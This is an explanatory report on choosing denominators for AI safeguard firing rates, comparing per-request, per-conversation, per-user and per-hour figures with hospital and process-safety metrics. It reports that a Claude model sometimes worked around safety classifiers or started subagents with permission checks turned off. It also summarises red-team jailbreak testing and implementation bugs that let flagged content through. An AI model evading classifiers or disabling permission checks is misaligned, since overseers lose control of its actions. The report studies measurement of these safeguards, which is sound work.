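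Fallback raises the same issue. When a refusal sends the next ten requests straight to a substitute model, the original model's layers screen only one of the eleven requests. A layer's denominator also excludes requests for which the layer timed out or failed to run. It includes requests the layer screened in shadow mode if the count includes shadow verdicts. The denominator for the whole stack includes every request that at least one layer screened.

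Few published rates make their scope clear. One exception is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or started subagents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of "monitored completions", where a completion is one output from the model. To work out how often this happened in total, a reader still needs the number of completions and the share that Anthropic monitored.

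### Converting a rate per request into a share of conversations

Suppose every request has the same chance *p* of setting off a layer, whatever happened on the requests before it. The chance that one request does not set off the layer is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* requests does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The rest of the conversations contain at least one firing:

share of conversations with a firing = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

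With *p* at 0.05%, the middle column of this table follows from the formula:

| Requests per conversation | All conversations equally likely to set off the layer | Only one conversation in 100 can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **10** | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| **100** | 4.9% | 1.0% |

The same classifier on the same traffic can therefore correctly be said to have a rate of 0.05% or 4.9%, depending on the denominator. Agents make *n* much larger than in an ordinary chat, and at 1,000 requests the formula gives 39%.

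The real share is usually lower than the formula's result because firings cluster. The right-hand column assumes that only one conversation in 100 touches a subject that can set off the layer, and that each request in those conversations has a 5% chance of doing so. The average over all requests is still 0.05%. But the other 99 conversations never produce a firing, so the share can't rise above 1%, however long the conversations get.

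Firings also cluster within a conversation. If 10,000 conversations of ten requests each had 50 firings spread at random, about 50 conversations, or 0.5%, would be affected. If each affected conversation instead had five firings, because the user kept rewording the request or the refused text stayed in the history, only ten conversations, or 0.1%, would be affected.

Two limits hold however the firings cluster. The number of conversations with a firing can't be greater than the number of firings, and a conversation of *n* requests can't contain more than *n* of them (counting at most one per request). When all conversations are the same length, this means

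*p* ≤ share of conversations with a firing ≤ *np*

If each conversation has ten requests and *p* is 0.05%, the share must lie between 0.05% and 0.5%. The formula's result is close to the upper limit, so it is better to treat it as a ceiling than as an estimate.

Real conversations vary in length, which also lowers the share. If 90 conversations in 100 have one request and the other ten have 91, the average is ten. At a *p* of 0.05%, the variation lowers the share only from 0.50% to 0.49%, but at a *p* of 1%, it lowers the share from 9.6% to 6.9%. Anyone with the log can avoid this error by counting the affected conversations directly.

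The formula works for misses as well as firings, but for misses *p* may rise during a conversation instead of staying constant. OpenAI says that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A miss rate measured on single prompts could therefore understate the risk in a long conversation, even after conversion.

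### Harms per admission and harms per patient-day

Hospitals have had to choose between similar denominators. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) covers 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. Internal reviewers found 588 harms, or 25.1 per 100 admissions. To test whether care had become safer, the researchers used harms per 1,000 patient-days and found no significant change over the six years.

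Patient-days account for the length of a stay. A hospital with 50 harms per 1,000 patient-days and an average stay of five days has 25 harms per 100 admissions. If it starts sending patients home after four days, harms per 100 admissions fall to 20, even though each day in the hospital is as dangerous as before. Conversations have the same weakness as admissions. A product that splits long chats into short ones will report fewer firings per conversation even if its users and safeguards haven't changed.

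A patient can suffer several harms, so the rate of 25.1 harms per 100 admissions is also different from the share of admissions with at least one harm. That share would have been about 22% if the 588 harms had fallen on patients at random. It was probably lower, because harms tend to cluster in the sickest patients.

An AI developer can likewise publish more than one rate. Episodes per 1,000 active users a month is the best headline rate, because each episode already belongs to one user and extra agent steps don't dilute it. One persistent user may have twenty episodes, so this rate differs from the share of users with an episode. The developer should also publish forbidden requests per million screened requests, which is the rate closest to the work the layers do. A developer that sells only through an API and doesn't know who the end users are will have to rely on requests, preferably with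 agent steps listed separately.

### The Claude Fable 5 session figure

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answered in Fable 5's place. Both figures describe the same early data, and both are limits, not exact values. The announcement does not define a session, which could be one chat, a period of continuous use or an agent's whole task.

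This rate is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries in Cunningham and colleagues' study, so the two figures don't show that Fable 5's safeguards fire a hundred times as often. The 0.05% comes from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and Anthropic deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests. The formula converts 0.05% per query to 4.9% for sessions of 100 requests, but the agreement with Fable 5's rate is a coincidence.

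The share of sessions in which a safeguard fires only loosely constrains the rate per request. If 5% of sessions had a firing and all sessions were the same length, the rate per request would be at least 0.5% with ten requests per session and at least 0.05% with a hundred. It could be as high as 5% if every request in the affected sessions set off a safeguard, though that is unlikely when later requests go straight to the substitute model. If sessions could be either length, the possible rates range from 0.05% to 5%, a factor of 100.

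At a launch, most customers would want to know how often they will notice the safeguards, and the share of sessions with a fallback is still a reasonable answer. But that share can understate how much work the safeguards affect, because long sessions have more chances to set off a classifier. Suppose 95 sessions have ten requests each and no fallback, while five have 200 requests and at least one fallback each. Only 5% of the sessions are affected, but they contain 1,000 of the 1,950 requests, or 51%.

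Outside testers can measure fallback only on their own tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. That rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, since a benchmark is not a sample of ordinary sessions. The choice of unit may also explain part of the difference. If a task takes 300 requests and each has a 1% chance of causing a fallback, the formula gives a fallback on 95% of tasks.

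The session figure also went out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The share of affected sessions does not fall by the same proportion. If each affected session had five such fallbacks and the new classifier removed 85% of them at random, 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, of those sessions would still have at least one, so the number of affected sessions would fall by 44%. The real fall was probably larger, because a classifier that learns to allow questions about lab results is likely to clear a whole conversation about them. Anthropic has since moved on to *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the June figure now describes an older model as well as an older classifier.

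### Comparing 0.38% with 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, but the two papers measured different things. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the newer paper, correctly calculates the drop as 87% and describes both figures as rates on harmless queries.

Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without their classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is so small, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points either way. The newer system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month in shadow mode, including any that the model would have refused anyway.

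The difference in unit could account for the whole gap. If a refusal at any turn was enough to count a conversation, and refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would become 0.38% per conversation with between seven and eight queries in each. The increase would be smaller if refusals clustered in the same conversations. If only the last reply counted, the older figure would be much closer to a per-query rate.

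Measuring only the increase, by contrast, understates the improvement. A conversation that both the model and the classifier would refuse adds nothing to the 0.38%, but an equivalent query adds to the 0.05%. Counting these refusals in both figures would raise the older one.

The classifiers also covered different subjects. The 0.38% is for a version trained to block chemical weapons information, while the 0.05% system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to this broader set of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. An even earlier prototype, built to be as robust as possible, refused about 44% of that traffic.

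The newer paper adds a third figure for the old design, 0.073% for what it calls the last generation. This figure comes from a different system than the 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues built their own pair of input and output classifiers to the old design, trained them on the broader set of weapons, and set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Sharma and colleagues had set theirs to allow far more refusals, up to an extra 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5% on its single-turn queries. The stricter limit and the change of unit probably explain much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073%.

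| Older figure | What it measures | Fall to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| **0.073%** | Queries refused by the rebuilt older design | 32% |
| **0.38%** | Extra conversations refused, chemical weapons only | 87% |
| **1.74%** | False positives on Claude.ai traffic, broader set of weapons | 97% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because both figures are shares of production queries and both systems cover the same subjects. It is still imperfect, since the systems guarded different models and the mix of products behind the traffic may have changed. A 32% fall is less impressive than 87%, but the case for the newer system doesn't depend on the 87% figure, because it also resisted attacks better and used about 3.5% as much computing for its classifiers.

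The word "harmless" in Anthropic's summary is also too strong, because both rates come from production traffic, where some refusals may have been correct.

### OpenAI's shares of users and messages

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave shares of both users and messages for three kinds of distress:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
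|---|---|---|
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| **Possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures count messages by what they indicate about the user's condition, whether or not a safeguard acted on them. They don't count demands, because a person in distress has usually not asked for anything the policy forbids.

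Publishing both units allows a calculation that neither would support alone. If active users send *n* messages a week on average, the average number of relevant messages per affected user is

*n* × share of messages ÷ share of users

OpenAI's page does not give *n*. If it is 25, users who show signs of psychosis or mania each send about 3.6 such messages a week, and users who show signs of emotional attachment each send five. If the messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread evenly over all users, the conversion formula would give 0.25% of users, more than three times the published 0.07%. These messages are therefore concentrated among fewer users, as one would expect with a condition that lasts longer than a single message.

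The same calculation would be wrong for suicide, because OpenAI used different criteria for the two columns. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. This broader definition raises the message figure, so dividing it by the user figure would exaggerate how many such messages each affected user sends.

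OpenAI also warns that the categories overlap, since one user can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. The share of users in at least one category is therefore at most 0.37%, the sum of the three shares. It could be as low as 0.15% if the largest group includes everyone in the other two.

A detector's false positives inflate a share of users more than a share of messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. If each user sends 25 messages a week and a single flag is enough to count a user, the detector would wrongly count up to 0.25% of users, more than any of the shares OpenAI published. A developer that reports a share of users should therefore check a sample of the users it counted, as well as a sample of individual messages.

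## Normalizing by hours of exposure, as the process industry does

Process companies divide their most serious events by the hours that people worked. Hours worked stand in for exposure hours, the hours during which such an event could have happened. The formula is

rate = events ÷ total work hours × 200,000

In *Normalization of Process Safety Metrics*, Wang (2012) explains the 200,000-hour multiplier as 100 people working 8 hours a day, 5 days a week, for 50 weeks. A rate of 1 therefore means one event a year for every 100 full-time workers. Three events in 1.2 million hours give a rate of 3 ÷ 1,200,000 × 200,000 = 0.5, or one event every two years for every 100 workers.

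### Which hours count

API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) counts the hours worked by employees, contractors and subcontractors. It excludes major construction projects, because a short project can involve far more hours than the plant's normal work and would lower the rate while it lasted. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA, 2016) tells companies to include the hours from all their manufacturing operations, not only from sites that had an event. An AI developer's denominator should likewise include products and months without a demand.

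API calculates a company-wide rate by adding up the events and the hours across sites before dividing. Suppose two of the three events happened at a site with 200,000 hours and one at a site with a million. The sites' rates are 2.0 and 0.2, and averaging them would give 1.1, more than twice the company's actual rate of 0.5.

API also allows a multiplier of 1,000,000, so that a company can use the same scale for process events as for injuries. The rate of 0.5 then becomes 2.5, so a reader needs to know the multiplier before comparing two companies. The million-hour formula for Tier 2 in API's guide contains the Tier 1 count, which is evidently a misprint.

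### A rate for releases, not for demands

CCPS gives the 200,000-hour formula only for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, which are actual releases of material or energy. It also gives a severity rate for Tier 1, which replaces the number of events with their total severity points. If the three events in the example were all Tier 1 and scored 1, 4 and 31 points, the severity rate would be 36 ÷ 1,200,000 × 200,000, or 6. Most of that comes from the 31-point event, but all three events count equally in the ordinary rate of 0.5.

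Demands are Tier 3 indicators, which CCPS calls "too facility-specific for benchmarking", although a company can report them locally for a single facility. API's guide likewise defines rates only for Tiers 1 and 2.

Two equally safe plants may record different numbers of demands because they run the same process with different numbers of safety devices and different set points. The count also depends on how carefully staff report. CCPS notes that near-miss reports often increase when a company starts a reporting programme, and it treats the initial increase as a good sign.

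A site can still track its own demands per hour over time, as long as its staffing and equipment stay roughly the same. But a developer that publishes demands per 200,000 hours can cite the process industry as precedent only for the formula, not for comparing companies' demands. The closest AI equivalent of a release is forbidden content that reached a user, or a forbidden action that an agent completed. Both are failures of the whole stack and should be much rarer than demands.

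### The argument over hours worked

API chose hours worked to balance available data, relevance to harm and suitability for different kinds of plant. Companies already record the hours for their injury statistics, and ICCA tells them to use the same figures for process safety event rates. The hours are relevant to harm because a release could injure more people when more are on site. API considered other denominators, including throughput and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, a score for how hazardous a process unit is, but judged that they did not strike this balance.

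The main objection is that staffing is a poor measure of how much hazardous process is running. Suppose the plant with three events in 1.2 million hours automates its control room and halves its hours. If it has three events again the next year, its rate doubles to 1.0, although the process is no more dangerous than before. Maintenance can also lower the rate. If contractors work an extra 300,000 hours while the plant is shut down for repairs, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though little of the process was running during those hours.

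Wang adds that some companies estimate hours worked from the number of workers, and that people usually work longer than the estimate assumes. If they work 10% longer, a reported rate of 0.55 should be 0.5. This error is small compared with the effect of automation, and better timekeeping would fix it.

Rates based on few events are also imprecise. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) criticises the total recordable incident rate, an injury rate that uses the same 200,000-hour scale and has been the main measure of safety performance for nearly 50 years. The problem is worse for process events, which are usually rarer than injuries. With three events in 1.2 million hours, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 per 200,000 hours. A different denominator would not narrow this interval in relative terms, because the uncertainty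 comes from having only three events.

Wang's thesis tests denominators that describe the process, including production volume, energy consumption and drilling depth, on published data from oil, gas and chemical companies. *Normalization of process safety lagging metrics* (Wang, Mentzer and colleagues, 2013) concludes that some of them could be used alongside hours worked. The evidence for any particular replacement is limited because Wang treats the rate per hour worked as the standard and compares the alternatives' trend lines with it. A denominator that corrected a real distortion in hours worked would produce a different trend, and so could do worse in this comparison.

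Operating hours avoid the staffing problem. Nuclear regulators, for example, count unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours that the reactor was critical. For demands, an engineer could also divide by the number of safety functions in service. A site with 200 safety functions and ten demands a year has 0.05 demands per function per year, which the engineer can compare with the rate the designers assumed. Dividing by the number of layers would work badly for an AI stack, because adding a fifth layer would cut the demands per layer by a fifth even if users asked for the same things.

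### Low-demand and high-demand operation

Engineers also use hours to express how often a safeguard fails. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for those in the process industry, classify safety functions by how often a demand occurs. A function is in low-demand mode if it faces no more than one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. Functions that keep the plant safe as part of its normal operation are in continuous mode.

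Engineers measure low-demand functions by their probability of failure on demand (PFD), and high-demand and continuous functions by their number of dangerous failures per hour. The two scales are equivalent at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.1 fails 0.1 times a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 0.00001 failures per hour. A PFD of 0.1 and 0.00001 failures per hour are the upper limits of safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) on the two scales.

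A safeguard's demand mode depends on how often there is something to stop, not on how often it checks. A pressure sensor takes readings all day, but its safety function is low-demand if the pressure rarely reaches the set point. The same applies to an AI classifier that judges every request. A chat product with 400 demands a month has one about every 1.8 hours, so its stack is in high-demand mode. A small company that uses the same stack for an internal tool might have one demand every two years, which is low-demand.

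The hourly scale gives odd results for such a stack. Suppose it fails on 2% of demands in both places:

| | Chat product | Internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands per year** | 4,800 | 0.5 |
| **Failures per year** | 96 | 0.01 |
| **Failures per hour** | 0.011 | 0.000001 |
| **Result** | About 1,100 times the SIL 1 limit per hour | Within SIL 1, by PFD |

The safeguard is equally good in both places, and the difference comes entirely from the number of demands. The hourly figure still fairly describes risk, since 96 failures a year are worse than one in a century, but it does not measure the stack's quality.

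The hourly scale suits hardware that breaks. A stuck valve stays stuck, so when demands are frequent, it will soon fail one. The number of accidents then depends mainly on how often valves stick, and additional demands make little difference. A classifier's miss is usually an error on one text, and the classifier may get the next one right. Each additional demand is another chance to fail, so PFD is the better measure of an AI layer even when demands are frequent.

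Some faults in AI safeguards do resemble a stuck valve. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier is. A fault like this affects every demand until someone fixes it, so its duration matters. At 400 demands a month, a six-hour fault would affect about three demands.

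### Three kinds of AI hours

Hours of use, hours that agents run and hours that a safeguard is in service are more plausible denominators than hours worked by a developer's own staff. Staff hours would be useless because a company can serve twice as many users without hiring anyone.

| Denominator | What it is good for | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours of active use** | Comparing chat products whose users work at a similar pace | The rule for when a user counts as active |
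| **Agent running hours** | Measuring how long agents act without supervision | Parallel agents, faster hardware, time spent waiting |
| **Hours in service** | Measuring outages and faults in a layer | Growth in traffic |

Hours of active use are the closest equivalent to hours worked. If the chat product's 200,000 users each spend three hours a month on it, its 400 demands come to 133 per 200,000 hours. But a chat log records when messages arrived, not how long someone spent reading or thinking, so the developer has to decide how much time each message represents. The fixed time slots that Sharma and colleagues used for testers are one way to do this, but the result depends on their length. If most visits consist of one quick question, lengthening the slots from five minutes to half an hour multiplies the hours by nearly six and divides the rate by the same factor.

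Agent running hours are much less stable. It takes 100 full-time workers a year to reach 200,000 hours, but ten thousand agents running at once reach that total in 20 hours. Suppose a user gives an agent a forbidden task that takes ten hours, and the stack stops it at the end. That is one demand in ten agent hours. If the user instead has 20 agents attempt the task in parallel and plans to keep the best result, the agents run for 200 hours. All the attempts came from one instruction, so they still count as one demand, and the rate falls to a twentieth of what it was.

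The developer could count elapsed time instead, so that 20 agents running for ten hours count as ten hours. This removes the distortion in that example but creates another when agents share the work. If the 20 agents split the original task and finish in half an hour, the rate per elapsed hour is 20 times higher than with one agent, although the user asked for the same thing.

An agent's speed also changes its hourly demand rate. If an agent takes 200 steps an hour and one step in 10,000 creates a demand, the rate is 20 per thousand hours. Hardware that doubles the agent's speed raises the rate to 40, while the rate per step stays the same. Waiting for a test to finish or a web page to load lowers the hourly rate, because it adds hours in which the agent does nothing that a layer could stop. The number of steps or requests is therefore a better denominator than hours for most agents.

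Hours do help when the hazard is unsupervised access. An agent that can change a company's servers overnight keeps encountering new instructions, files and errors, and nobody may notice a harmful action until morning. A developer could report the hours for which agents had such access without a human check, along with the number of agents and the steps they took, because hours alone don't distinguish a slow agent from a fast one.

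A layer that runs all day is in service for about 730 hours a month whether it screens a thousand requests or ten million. Demands per service hour therefore rise with traffic, which is the effect a denominator is supposed to remove. Counting hours for each copy of the classifier separately would follow traffic more closely, but the total would then depend on how many requests each copy can handle. Service hours are best used to measure availability. If a layer was down for six hours in a 730-hour month, it was unavailable 0.8% of the time, and the other layers had to handle up to about 0.8% of demands without it.

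### Hours of red-team testing

Hours are most useful when they measure human effort, such as the time red-teamers spend trying to break a safeguard. Sharma and colleagues estimated about 4,720 hours of testing (90% confidence interval about 3,240 to 7,420), using a slot length fitted to survey answers from 69 testers.

That interval is wide because the team tested the method on hours it had not been fitted to. They repeatedly fitted the slot length on 45 of the testers and predicted the total for the other 24. The interval contained the true total 90% of the time only when it covered 99.9% of the estimates produced by resampling the survey. An ordinary 90% range from the same resampling would have greatly overstated the estimate's precision.

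The team also removed requests that arrived too fast for a person to have typed them, and the estimate changed by less than 150 hours. This small change supports using the figure as an estimate of human effort, but it also illustrates a limit of the method. A script that sends a thousand attempts within one slot adds no more time than a person who sends one.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to API logs, using five-minute slots, and estimated that about 198,000 attempts on their production-grade system took 1,736 hours. That is about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. The true pace may have been different, because they counted attempts only from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, and they do not say whether they restricted the hours in the same way.

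Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that answered more than five of the eight test questions in enough detail. The rate depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| **Per thousand attempts** | 0.005 |
| **Per thousand hours** | 0.58 |
| **Per 200,000 hours** | 115 |

The last figure can't be compared with a refinery's rate of 0.5, because the testers spent their hours trying to cause the event and refinery workers spend theirs trying to prevent it.

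The rate per thousand hours also depends on the slot length. The 1,736 hours equal about 20,800 active five-minute slots. If each were the only active slot in its half hour, using half-hour slots would raise the total to about 10,400 hours and lower the rate to 0.10 per thousand. If the testers worked without breaks, the total would hardly change and the rate would stay near 0.58. The slot length doesn't affect the rate per attempt in either case.

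The tester who found the vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but testing took 1,736 hours in total for that one finding. The total is the better basis for estimating the effort a typical group of attackers would need, because it includes everyone who tried and failed. Still, the 30 hours are a warning that one skilled person may succeed in less than a working week.

Hours and attempts can also give different comparisons between systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost the same number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in their exchange classifier (0.0089) and an early two-stage system (0.0088). But the two-stage system looked weaker when measured by time, because testers took an average of 33 hours to find each vulnerability, less than for the exchange classifier. The two-stage testers had sample questions and grading rubrics, which the team found made testing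 more efficient, so they may have achieved more per hour.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly measure the rate per attempt because they expect it to depend less on how much testing each system received. This is sensible for comparing classifiers, but a developer should also publish the hours, the slot length and the tools testers had, because an attacker who can automate attempts may care little about needing 200,000 of them but still has to spend time devising an attack that works.

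## Computing, comparing and publishing the rate

A hypothetical week on a chat product can show how a developer calculates a published rate from a log. That week, 50,000 active users spend 40,000 hours on the product and hold 200,000 conversations, in which they make 1,000,000 requests and use 2 billion tokens.

### From 10,020 firings to 5,020 demands

The log contains 600 blocks by the input classifier, 300 stops by the output classifier and 120 human reviews. It also contains an estimated 9,000 model refusals, after correction for the refusal detector's errors. In 100 cases, the output classifier stopped a reply in which the model was already refusing. Of the 120 reviews, 100 covered conversations that a layer had flagged and 20 covered conversations that none had.

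| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Add up the firings** | 600 + 300 + 9,000 + 120 | 10,020 firings |
| **Set the reviews aside** | 10,020 − 120 | 9,900 stops |
| **Remove double stops** | 9,900 − 100 | 9,800 requests |
| **Group by conversation** | From the log | 5,000 conversations |
| **Add the misses that reviewers found** | 5,000 + 20 | 5,020 demands |

The example counts one demand per conversation, which is rougher than counting episodes but needs no quiet period. It also assumes that all 9,800 stopped requests were forbidden, whereas a real log would contain false alarms. If a labelled sample showed that 10% of the 5,000 conversations contained only false alarms, 4,500 would remain and the total would be 4,520.

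The last 20 demands are failures, because forbidden content passed every layer. Users reported these conversations, so each counts as one failure, and 20 is a minimum. If reviewers had instead found 20 failures by reading a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, those 20 would represent about 2,000 failures. The total would then be about 7,000 demands, and the failure rate would be 29% instead of 0.4%.

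Dividing 5,020 by each measure of use gives five rates:

| Denominator | Amount of use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 1,000,000 | 5.02 per 1,000 |
| **Conversations** | 200,000 | 25.1 per 1,000 |
| **Tokens** | 2 billion | 2.51 per million |
| **Active users** | 50,000 | 100.4 per 1,000 |
| **Hours of active use** | 40,000 | 125.5 per 1,000 |

In this week, 2,000 users make two demands each and ten users make 102 each, so 2,010 people, or 4% of users, make all 5,020 demands. The rate per user therefore does not mean that 10% of users made a forbidden request.

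### How uncertain the count is

An interval is useful even though the developer counted the whole week and not a sample of it. Most readers want to know whether a different number next week means that something has changed, and the count would vary by chance even if nothing had.

If demands occurred independently, the standard deviation of the count would be about its square root. The 95% margin would then be 1.96 × √5,020, or about ±139 demands, which is less than 3% of the total.

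These demands are not independent, because one person can make a hundred of them. It is more realistic to treat the users as independent and let each one bring a whole group of demands. The margin then comes from squaring each user's number of demands and adding up the squares:

1.96 × √(2,000 × 2² + 10 × 102²) = 1.96 × √112,040 ≈ 656

The squares give heavy users more weight, because the total drops by 102 if one of them stays away. If 5,020 users had made one demand each, the same formula would give a margin of 139. The actual margin of 656 is 13% of the total, and all five rates have the same percentage margin. The rate per 1,000 users, for example, could be from about 87 to 114.

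The ten heavy users account for 20% of the demands but 93% of the sum of squares. Another week might easily have had five such users or 18, and allowing for that variation makes the interval lopsided, from roughly 4,460 to 5,890 demands. A developer could also publish the ten users' demands separately. The other 4,000 demands have a margin of error of only about 175, so a change in ordinary use would be much easier to detect.

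Real users don't fall into two groups, but a computer can estimate the interval by resampling. It draws 50,000 users at random from the week's list, allowing repeats, and adds up their demands. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the totals gives the interval. It has to draw users rather than single demands, because resampling single demands would give the margin of 139 again.

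Sometimes the organisation is a better unit than the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards limiting Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If all that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect about 30% of their requests. One such customer could change the count more than thousands of ordinary users. A developer that sells to companies should therefore add up each organisation's demands before squaring the total.

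The refusal detector adds its own error. With about 6,000 labelled replies, a refusal rate near 1% has a margin of about 0.09 percentage points, or 900 refusals in a million requests. Each affected conversation has 1.96 stopped requests on average, so 900 refusals amount to about 460 demands. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total margin is √(656² + 460²), or about 800 demands.

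Comparing two weeks requires a wider margin, because both counts vary. If each has a margin of 656, the margin for the difference is 656 × √2, or about 928 demands. A change of less than 18% could therefore be due to chance. The formula for independent demands would put that limit at 4%, so a developer that used it would treat a 10% rise as real when it might only reflect five more heavy users. The refusal detector's errors matter less in this comparison, as long as its error rates stay the same.

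Reporting by month would reduce the margin to about 6.5% of the total, if the four weeks are similar and the heavy users are different people each week. If the same ten people return every week, the extra weeks add less information about how many heavy users there are, though comparisons between weeks become more precise.

### When a new product changes the mix

The next week the developer launches an agent product, which adds 1,000,000 requests, 10,000 conversations and 200 demands. Chat use stays the same. The total is now 5,220 demands in 2,000,000 requests, or 2.61 per 1,000, which is 48% lower than the week before. The chat product is no safer. The rate fell because the agent makes many calls for each instruction, so it contributes half the requests but only 4% of the demands.

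The rates based on the other denominators change much less. The rate per 1,000 conversations falls from 25.1 to 24.9. If the agent's users are among the same 50,000 people, the rate per 1,000 users rises from 100.4 to 104.4, which correctly reflects the 200 extra demands.

The simplest correction is to publish separate rates, 5.02 per 1,000 requests for chat and 0.20 for the agent. Readers can then see that chat has not changed and that the agent started at a low rate per call. With a dozen products, someone will still want one figure for the trend. The developer can calculate it by multiplying each product's current rate by that product's share of requests in a reference week, then adding the results. This holds the product mix fixed. Epidemiologists call the method direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

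Suppose that in the third week chat demands rise by 20% and agent use triples. With the second week's half-and-half mix as the reference, the two methods give opposite trends:

| | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat: demands / requests** | 5,020 / 1,000,000 | 6,024 / 1,000,000 |
| **Agent: demands / requests** | 200 / 1,000,000 | 600 / 3,000,000 |
| **Overall rate per 1,000 requests** | 2.61 | 1.66 |
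| **Rate at the fixed mix** | 2.61 | 3.11 |

The overall rate falls by 37% although chat got worse and the agent did not improve. The fixed-mix rate rises by 19%, almost as much as the chat rate. However, a fixed mix can't include a product that did not exist in the reference week, and it becomes less relevant as use changes. The developer has to update the mix periodically, perhaps once a year, and publish one period under both the old mix and the new one. The developer should also keep the separate rates for chat and the agent, because neither the overall rate nor the fixed-mix rate shows when risky users move from one to the other.

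The choice of model can change the mix in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions, but Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A laboratory that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore start to see biology fallbacks without changing its questions. Users of Claude's apps can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged conversation pauses instead of moving to another model, and API customers get no fallback until they configure it. Counts of stopped requests are therefore more comparable across these groups than counts of fallbacks.

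A fallback rate can also be estimated from published pass rates. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives three for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam: 22.8% on tasks the model answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, about 15% of them went to Opus 4.8, because (22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) is 0.15. The fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%, so the same safeguards can produce very different rates on different sets of tasks.

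### When a classifier changes

A series breaks when a change in the safeguards or in the recording changes the count by itself. Fable 5 went through several breaks in its first three months:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Likely effect on a count of firings |
|---|---|---|
| **June 9** | Launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked | Sets the starting level |
| **Week of June 10** | Replaced hidden limits on frontier model development with visible fallbacks | Up |
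| **June 12 to July 1** | Suspended the model for all users | No data |
| **July 1** | Restored access with a new cyber classifier | Up |
| **August 7** | Announced a retrained biology classifier | Down |
| **September 1** | Released Fable 5.1 with revised cyber safeguards | Down |

The June change affected both how flagged requests were handled and what a log would show. According to the launch statement that Willison quotes, Fable 5 itself would still answer flagged requests about frontier model development, but hidden safeguards would make it less effective. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. At 0.03% of traffic, a log of a million requests would show about 300 more refusals, even if users asked for the same things.

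The July classifier raised the count in a different way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained it to stop a particular way around the safeguards, and that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. But it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a rise in cyber firings that month would be poor evidence that more people were attempting attacks.

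In August the count fell instead, with biology fallbacks down about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. The company had set the original classifier to block almost everything in biology so that it could release the model sooner. It then rewrote the rules that define forbidden and allowed content, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It made these changes to remove false alarms, so the drop does not mean that requests for dangerous biology fell.

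A developer can bridge such a break by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored traffic. The users and their requests are then identical, so any difference comes from the classifiers. For an invented week with 1,000 biology firings, an 85% fall might look like this:

| | New classifier fires | New classifier does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old classifier fires** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
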